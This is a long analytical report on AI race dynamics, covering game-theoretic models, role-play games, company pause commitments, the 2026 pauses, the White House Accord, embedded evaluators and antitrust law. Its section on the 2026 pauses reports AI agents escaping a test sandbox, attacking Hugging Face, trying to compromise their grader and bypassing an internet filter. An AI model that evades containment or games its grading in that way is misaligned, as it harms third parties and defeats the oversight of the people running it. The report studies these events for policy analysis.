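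Tan argues that nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that does not attack survives. Its payoff from waiting is then about 0 instead of −40, so with the same numbers it would attack only if V were above 62.5. That threshold rises with D, so the prospect of a worse war deters attack more strongly in a nuclear standoff.

A state's confidence in its own engineers makes the race worse. If a state believes that its system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.78, it has an extra reason to go first, worth 0.02 times D. The lowest V at which it would deploy falls from 12.5 to 7.5, and to 2.5 if D is 400. The states that most fear a catastrophe may therefore rush the most. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not stop such a race by itself, since it would only raise each side's estimate of D.

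Tan proposes two remedies. Under the first, a regulator would make the leader post collateral, which it would forfeit if it deployed an uncertified system. To make the leader weigh both states' losses, the collateral would have to be 2D, which Tan admits nobody could pay if D were the loss from global ruin. This remedy would also need an outside enforcer, which states do not have. Under the second, the states would agree to share the prize. In the example, the follower would have to receive 44% of V, and it would be relying on the winner to hand over that share after the winner had become far stronger.

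Tan's result depends heavily on his having states compare leading only with following, and not with a world in which nobody deploys. In the example, that world is worth 0 to each state, which is better than the −10 it gets by leading. Suppose that each state can either hold back or rush, and that if both rush, each has an even chance of being first. The payoffs are then 0 if both hold back, −40 for holding back alone, −10 for rushing alone and −25 if both rush. This is a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 0.6. If D doubles, the threshold falls to 0.23, so a worse catastrophe makes cooperation easier once the states can refrain together.

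Tan anticipates part of this. He writes that the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, in which a high risk of catastrophe can make restraint stable, describes states deciding whether to start a race. His own model begins when the race is under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given. That may be realistic if a rival is about to deploy. But the two states most need to know whether the other will hold back, and Tan's model assumes that it won't.

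### When a pause is in a state's own interest

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each of the two states chooses to race or to pause. The contest can end in a safe win, worth 1, a safe loss, worth 1 − W, or a catastrophe, in which both states lose C. W is the winner's advantage and has much the same role as enmity in the Armstrong model. A system built by a state that paused is completely safe, while one built by a state that raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. Even if both states pause, one of them eventually wins.

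A state's expected payoff is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s is its own safety level and r its rival's, each either 1 or 0.85. Racing improves the odds of beating a paused rival, and it does so more when there is little technological uncertainty (σ) about what it takes to build superintelligence. At a σ of 0.1, a state that races against an equally capable rival that has paused wins 82% of the time.

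With two equal states and a winner that takes everything (W = 1), the formula gives:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | Only this state pauses | Only this state races | Both race | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.28 | none, it always races |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.06 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.33 | −0.03 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.50 | −0.55 | −0.04 | −0.48 | 0.13 |
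| 10 | 0.50 | −1.04 | −0.53 | −1.08 | 0, it always pauses |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the next three are stag hunts. In the last row, a state gains by pausing even if its rival races. The state will probably lose the race, so its only reason to pause is to make a reckless victory less likely.

Two cost thresholds separate these cases. Let q be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and let B be (1 − s)/σ, with s at its racing level of 0.85. If the rival has paused, a state should pause when:

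C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

If the rival is racing, it should pause when:

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

For equal states, the thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. A leader faces a lower q than the laggard, so both its thresholds are lower. The leader would probably win anyway, so it has less to gain from taking risks. The next table shows what happens as its lead grows.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
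|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues call the case in the fourth column "Subversion". The leader is so far ahead, and so afraid of a catastrophe, that it pauses regardless of what the laggard does, and the laggard uses the pause to try to overtake it. More trust would not help, because the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader had paused.

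They also write that a race is most likely between states that are nearly level. Their formulas differ slightly, since the range of costs that makes racing the only stable outcome is widest, at 3.1, when the leader has a 79% chance of winning. The laggard then gains a lot by racing against a paused leader, and the leader is not far enough ahead to pause while the laggard races. Level states can pause at lower costs if they trust each other, but without trust they would pause only at a much higher C.

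Reducing the winner's advantage, W, from 1 to 0.7 makes a pause easier. The thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 while keeping W at 1 lowers the original thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less likely to decide who wins.

None of these thresholds is high if a catastrophe could mean human extinction. A government would pause even while an equal rival raced if it thought losing control was ten times as bad as winning was good. If real governments are racing anyway, they presumably consider the danger smaller or less likely than it is in the model. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, and officials who trust their own laboratories may well use a lower figure. The model also ties the risk from racing to the speed gained, so it cannot represent a state that believes it can move fast at little risk.

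### Why the models disagree, and what information does

Both models treat a catastrophe as a loss to both states, and both can be set so that the loser gets nothing. They differ in whether a state can change the probability of catastrophe by holding back. In Tan's main model, a state can't, because someone will deploy and the system is equally dangerous whoever does. In the other model, the risk for two equal states is 15% if both race, about 12% if one pauses and zero if both do. The loss from a catastrophe therefore affects the choice between racing and pausing, and a large enough loss deters both states from racing.

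Which is more realistic probably depends on when the states choose. While neither state is close to finishing, they can still call off the race, and a pause has time to produce safer systems. If one learns that the other will deploy next week, Tan's comparison is closer to the choice it faces. A state might therefore have good reasons to agree to a pause early and equally good reasons to break it late. Neither model shows this change, since Tan derives his thresholds from payoffs at a single moment and Roussel and colleagues let each state choose only once. Roussel and colleagues also assume, optimistically, that a pause makes the eventual system completely safe.

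The danger of a race also depends on what states know about each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models competitors that can trade safety for performance in a race where a disaster would harm everyone. In the model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance is likely to decide the winner. A state that learns its rival's capability has less reason to take risks if it finds itself far ahead or far behind, but more if the two are nearly level.

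Good intelligence about a rival's programme could ease one race and speed up another. Tan expects both effects in the same race. Reliable monitoring would reassure states as long as it showed that neither could deploy soon. Towards the end of the race, it could panic the state that was behind into releasing an untested system.

### People playing governments

Formal models take a state's preferences as given, whereas players in a role-play exercise have to decide what their government wants. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising that three of the researchers ran between September 2020 and July 2024. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) introduced an earlier, looser version, which had already had 30 sessions by then.

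Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play the United States, China and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years, in which a team chooses up to two policy actions it has devised and divides its research effort among possible technologies. All teams commit to their moves before seeing what the others have done, and they can keep their own moves secret. A facilitator decides the results, often with dice. A team that reaches the most advanced level of AI rolls dice to determine whether its system is safe, and a single unsafe system means a bad outcome for everyone.

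Gruetzemacher and colleagues give most frequencies in words:

| Event | How often it happened |
|---|---|
| Companies raced when all research was public | almost always |
| States raced by backing companies | in most games |
| States raced directly, often after nationalising a company or forming a partnership with it | in a large minority |
| States agreed to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly | in a few games, and defections were common |
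| A team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns | never |

The last row is the most striking because facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game, and many players knew the risks before they started. This result fits Tan's account of the end of a race. But games often went better when players paused earlier, before anyone had reached the most advanced level, which is the kind of restraint Roussel and colleagues have in mind.

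Players in company roles spent much of their time urging governments to take safety seriously, then neglected it themselves as the game neared its end. Gruetzemacher and colleagues judged them less responsible than either government team. China's players usually worked so closely with their company that the two acted as one. American companies often acted without their government's knowledge, and even when they partnered with it, they tended to keep the final decision on deployment.

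The government teams were more likely to turn a race into a war. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the other from finishing, because it expected to lose its independence otherwise. The facilitators came to believe that good outcomes often required a prior agreement to respect each state's autonomy, whoever won. In the pause model, such an agreement would lower W. But they also saw that nothing obvious would stop the winner from breaking it. Building up cyber power was often more destabilising than building up armed forces. The facilitators suggest that this may be because players could do it in secret, which is what we would expect from Jervis's point about visibility.

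These games are weak evidence of how often real governments would race or cooperate. The facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the study, partly from memory because only 17 of the 43 games had a completed record form. Some of the patterns are also built into the rules. Companies pull ahead unless governments act early, and an American attempt to nationalise a company must pass extra checks. After the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may ask each team in private whether it wants to cheat, which prompts them to consider it.

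The participants were unusual as well. At least 39 games included people with expert knowledge of the field, and all five games at conferences took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. Most players came from the United States and Europe, including those who played China's leaders. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that China was more consistent and more careful than the United States, but this largely reflects how Westerners imagine China. The games are more useful for showing how a race might unfold and for finding moves that a model with two choices leaves out.

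### Is a state a single player?

Both the race-or-pause model and the suicide region assume that a state has one fixed set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governments also play "nested games" at home. For example, an American president's party wants to win the next election and may choose what helps it now over what is best for the country in the long run.

Suppose that in their formula C, the harm from a catastrophe, is 3 for the country, but its leaders give that harm only half its weight because it would probably come after they had left office. C is then 1.5 for them, just below the threshold of 1.6 for equal states. The country would be better off pausing if it trusted its rival to pause too, but its leaders will race however much they trust the rival.

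Elections also affect what the other side can expect. Suppose a government is 90% sure that its rival's present leaders would keep to a pause, but there is a 40% chance that new leaders will replace them before it ends, and the new leaders would be as likely to break the pause as to keep it. The overall probability that the rival keeps to the pause is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.74. When C is 2, the trust threshold is 0.79, so the possible change of government is enough to prevent a pause that both governments want.

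In the games, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and existing agreements. The extent of the damage depended on how people chose to play the new president, so the result is little guide to any real politician. But a real change of president has already altered American AI policy. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to share safety test results with the government, as a sign that states increasingly fear losing control of AI. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

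A government can be divided even when its leaders stay the same. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, Allison argued that what looks like a state's choice often results from bargaining among officials or from organisations following their routines. Soviet crews in Cuba built secret missile sites to the standard layout they used at home, which helped American analysts recognise them. Similarly, a foreign ministry could agree to slow down AI development while a military agency carried on with a project that nobody had told it to stop. A rival that discovered the project could not easily tell poor coordination from deliberate cheating.

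Companies have internal conflicts too, and a board can quickly replace a chief executive. But courts can still enforce the company's contracts under its new chief executive, while no court can make a new government keep the treaties it inherits.

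## Company promises to slow down, 2023 to 2026

A company's public promise to slow down is usually not a contract with its rivals, so a court has little to enforce and the company can rewrite the promise later. OpenAI and Anthropic each made such a promise before 2024, and each had backed away from it by the spring of 2026.

### Two early promises

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI said it was worried about a race late in development that left no time for adequate safety precautions.

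The clause would take a close rival out of the race at the point where, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close rival does the most harm. It also assumes almost no enmity, since OpenAI would be helping someone else to win. But OpenAI alone would judge whether the other project shared its values and how likely it was to succeed. A company that wanted to keep racing could easily find fault on either count. The same charter also required OpenAI to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because the company thought policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

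OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later described the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure that gave the company the right incentives. Euronews (2026) reported in April 2026 that OpenAI would no longer step aside in this way. The company's new principles left out the clause, although the charter was still on its website in June. Also in April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and that the only solution was to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. Sharing the technology may prevent one company from becoming too powerful, but it doesn't give any company a reason to stop for a safer competitor.

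Anthropic's promise had a clearer trigger. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have the next level of safeguards in place. Otherwise it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", regardless of what anyone else did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording.

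Anthropic (2026) explained that it had wanted to force itself to finish safeguards before a launch, and to start a "race to the top" in which other companies would copy it. Some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union began requiring developers to publish such documents. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with chemical and biological weapons.

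However, the promise was never seriously tested, because Anthropic could meet ASL-3 with reasonable effort and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below. Two months later it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It gave practical reasons for both changes in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

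Other developers made their standards depend on what their rivals did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under such clauses, one company's defection can lead another to lower its standards.

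### Anthropic makes its promise conditional

Anthropic dropped the unconditional pause from version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It described the change as "driven by a collective action problem". It argued that if one careful developer stopped while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

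The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it recommends to the whole industry. An appendix lists the situations in which Anthropic will still delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Situation when Anthropic's safeguards fall short | Policy of 2023 | Policy of February 2026 |
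|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| A close rival is careless, or the evidence is unclear | Pause | No promise to delay |

Anthropic no longer promises to wait if it is in a close race with a careless rival, a situation in which Armstrong and colleagues expect some of the deepest cuts in safety.

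Even the condition in the second row is hard to meet, because Anthropic wants strong evidence about every competitor that has such a model or soon will. If four rivals each had an independent 90% chance of meeting the standard, there would be only a 66% chance that all four did. If every developer adopted the same appendix, they would be in something like a stag hunt. They might all keep strong safeguards because the others did, or none might, and no one would have broken a promise in either case.

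There is still a good argument for the change. As in repeated games, a company that promises to match careful rivals gives them an extra reason to be careful, which a promise to pause whatever happens does not. But Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether its rivals are being careful.

Some of Anthropic's reasons did not concern competition. It found that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Larger laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Some of the safeguards might also be beyond any single company. RAND calls the level of security needed to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not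 possible". If a company could not meet a standard even without competitors, its problem is not one of collective action, and the old policy might have required it to stop indefinitely.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it dropped the pledge, so dropping it was not in itself a defection. The company also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases. But the episode shows that an unconditional promise does little to bind the company that makes it. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose a change, and its board can approve it after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company. The competitor appendix was still in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the fourth revision since February.

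### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's guide to joint slowdowns, reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), slowed other development and stopped work on Astra, its next model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the pause covered training meant for deployment and lasted two weeks, while the largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

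Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in late September, this time pausing most training and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had got past an internet filter during training (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI told the AP that it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

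Each pause followed a company's own security failure and dealt mainly with the kind of work that had gone wrong, so a company with no competitors would have had much the same reasons to stop. A company that paused as part of its strategy towards rivals would be expected to ask for something in return, or to resume if nobody followed, but these accounts mention no such condition. OpenAI's condition for resuming in September concerned its own safeguards, not what Anthropic or Google did.

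The evidence of coordination is limited to talks between the companies. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. The three were also discussing an industry standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. These talks may have made a pause less frightening, but they do not show that any company paused because another had agreed to.

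The pauses also suggest that stopping for a few weeks harms a leading developer less than the argument for version 3.0 might imply. In September, Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* still described OpenAI and Anthropic as dominating the frontier. A year-long pause would be much riskier for a company whose rivals kept going.

### The call to pace the frontier

More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which is often described as an employees' letter. Fudenberg and Koh report that the signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development. They appealed to a government because no company could supply those tools for the whole industry.

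Amodei asked for the slowdown itself on 12 September. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

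In 2023, Amodei had seen little sense in a pause because models were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying the dangers with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that with current models, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By pacing he meant allowing enough time for companies to make their models safe and for outsiders to confirm it, not halting training.

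His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

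Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which is also the least risky. If only one company lets evaluators in, it has some extra costs and may reveal embarrassing facts, but it can keep developing at full speed. A company that took the second step alone would fall behind. The first step could nevertheless make the second easier to verify.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and pledged that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, expressed support. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities could reduce misuse by customers, but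 it would not prevent a laboratory accident like the one in July. It would also make rivals' progress harder to see, which weakens pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, did not endorse the call. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that laboratories already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. He said that refusing to sell faster cars until they are safe is different from giving up on better cars. But the OpenAI test that harmed Hugging Face was internal, so customers could not have protected the company by choosing a safer chatbot.

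### The White House Accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown, but on 29 September he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's chief executive, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

Under the accord, each company should monitor what its models can do during training and deployment, give an internal team the power to verify this, submit to an independent outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. None of these four layers of control limits how fast a company may develop AI, which may be why a critic of the slowdown could sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Incumbent Advantage*, an AI Central newsletter article hostile to the accord, points out that the text has only 308 words, uses "should" throughout and sets no deadlines or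 penalties.

The accord barely changes any payoff in the two-by-two game, because a company that ignores it faces no fine and its rivals get no right to respond. It could raise trust slightly if the outside auditors publish their findings. AI Central argues that every leading laboratory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, the companies promised very little beyond what they were already doing.

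The day after the ceremony, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, disclosed that it was investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies contained their agents and what they told the public. Unlike the accord, such an investigation can compel executives to testify, so the government came closer here to being an outside enforcer.

### What the evaluators can see

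Anthropic began carrying out its promise in October. Six people from METR received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish their findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions to protect information such as customer data and some details of model architecture. Boero (2026) also reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company would have no veto.

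Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing some safety information could help malicious people or competitors, so the company shows it to evaluators and lets them report their conclusions. Anthropic requires the evaluators to be independent, so they cannot own its shares. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and has begun early discussions with Hugging Face, the target of the July attack.

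OpenAI followed on 16 November by reaching agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, another tester of advanced models. METR is to examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is to analyse what happens inside models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord.

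Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out more of the terms. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert alignment or control, either their own or their successors'. They will check whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions limit what it can prove.

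Critics objected that this was much less than Altman had pledged. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but saw the reference to the accord as a retreat from Altman's stronger promise.

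The restrictions matter because an evaluator who sees only what a company selects may miss what the company has overlooked. thezvi later argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that no laboratory had given evaluators full employee-like access, because even a well-meaning one has intellectual property to protect. Admitting evaluators therefore carries a small risk for a company, which grows with how much they are allowed to see.

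METR now works inside both companies, but its published assignments concern safety and alignment, and the companies have announced no common pace for it to check. If they did, METR would be well placed to confirm that each was keeping to it. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed putting speed limits into law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted legislation to require risk assessments and testing with audits and embedded evaluators, stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the frontier in general. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, but he still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

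### What antitrust law allows

Amodei's second step, unlike his first, faces a legal obstacle. The Sherman Act, the founding US antitrust law, forbids agreements between rivals that reduce an industry's output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as such an agreement, because its purpose is to slow the development of better products.

This provision applies to agreements, so a company that slows down on its own does not break it. A joint slowdown would leave each company less exposed to its rivals, but its legality is uncertain. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 8, 0, 6 and 3, suppose that an agreement to cooperate would cost each company 1 in lawsuits. The value of joint cooperation falls from 8 to 7, and the trust threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.75. If the lawsuits cost 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and trust no longer helps. Companies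 could avoid that cost by slowing down without an agreement, but each would then have to guess what the others would do.

The legal risk depends on what the companies agree on. Lehane thought that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could talk about safety without a waiver. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, several antitrust experts agreed that existing law leaves room for cooperation against catastrophic risks, and pointed to an earlier statement by the American authorities that companies may share information on cybersecurity. Amodei thought that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The two positions are closer than they look, because the waiver described in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) goes well beyond exchanging safety information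 and would let rivals discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

Lawyers disagree about whether antitrust law allows such limits. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the end. He thought the doctrine of ancillary restraints would protect it, because the doctrine lets rivals accept a restriction that is a reasonable part of a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, was more pessimistic. Antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output and only then at the motive. He therefore thought the laboratories had made a slowdown hard to defend by calling for one, when they could have announced joint work on safety protocols and let later releases follow as a side effect.

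A safety agreement can also break the law if it limits how far companies can go on safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on emissions-reducing technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Roger Alford, a law professor and former official in the antitrust division, warned that AI companies could face a similar charge if they agreed to hold back safety measures. Developers could reduce this risk by agreeing on minimum safety measures that each remains free to exceed.

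American law already protects some joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh a joint venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and can limit the damages the venture has to pay. The law firm Holland & Knight says the act only partly protects agreements to slow down, and advises companies to involve the government and possibly seek a new antitrust exemption from Congress. Directors would also have to consider their duties to shareholders, and companies would need to protect their trade secrets while proving that they had slowed down.

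Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, and the Trump administration had called the request "moat-digging" (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

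Companies that agree to slow down risk private lawsuits even if the government does not act. Four subscribers to AI chatbots have filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that an agreement to slow down gives them less for their money. They date the coordination from July, when the leading laboratories signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The plaintiffs accept that AI development should slow for safety, but object to private companies setting the terms among themselves. It is unclear whether there was any agreement for a court to strike down, since Altman had only said that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin.

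OpenAI also faces the opposite accusation in a lawsuit that California filed in November. The suit alleges some 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put rapid development ahead of safety. A company facing both accusations has legal reasons to be careful on its own but to avoid agreeing with its rivals that they will all be careful.

A statute would avoid much of the difficulty. If Congress set a limit on the pace of AI development, companies that obeyed it would not be making an agreement with each other, and the limit would also bind developers that never wanted to slow down.

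### Whom a slowdown would protect

Ferguson suspected that the leading companies wanted barriers against newcomers. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the request a pretext for a cartel. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He argues that a company in that position should not decide how fast everyone may go.

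Whether pacing protects incumbents depends on its form. A limit on the most advanced systems binds the leaders first and gives smaller companies time to catch up. Embedded evaluators, audits and special board committees favor large companies, which can spread the cost over far more revenue. AI Central makes this point about the White House Accord, whose signatories suggested that it might later make sense to turn its measures into law. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs.

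Amodei gave the critics some reason for concern when he wrote that coordinated pacing could buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown that preserves everyone's position is attractive to a leader because it carries little risk, but a challenger might refuse it because it would lose the chance to move up. A challenger would more readily accept a slowdown that let it draw level, though Anthropic would find that harder to offer.

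The same objection arises between countries. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". But antitrust law doesn't apply to governments, so two that want to slow down together need no waiver. They can discuss speed openly, set a common limit and reward each other for keeping it, while company executives who did the same could be taken to court. Governments have this freedom because no outside authority can enforce rules on them, which also means that nobody can hold them to the limit.

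## Government support for private AI developers in the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have so far made little use of their freedom to agree on a slowdown in AI development. They have mostly helped their own developers get electricity, land, money and contracts. They differ in how much control they keep over the companies they help.

### What Washington offers its companies

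The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. On its website, the White House introduces the plan by saying the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". According to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's summary, *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, the plan's goals are not binding, but it directs federal agencies to remove regulations that might slow AI development.

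Much of the help concerns electricity and building sites. The administration says in the plan that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. It wants faster permits and a larger grid. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the administration also wants to exempt data centres from some environmental reviews and open federal land to them. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres.

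The US government is also an important customer. The Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Over roughly the same period, the data analysis company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI, which prepares training data, won one worth $249 million. Sitaraman and Parek (2025) warn in *The Global Rise of Public AI* that buying AI from a few dominant companies can leave a government dependent on them and less able to understand the technology. A dependent government would also find it harder to punish those companies for cutting safety.

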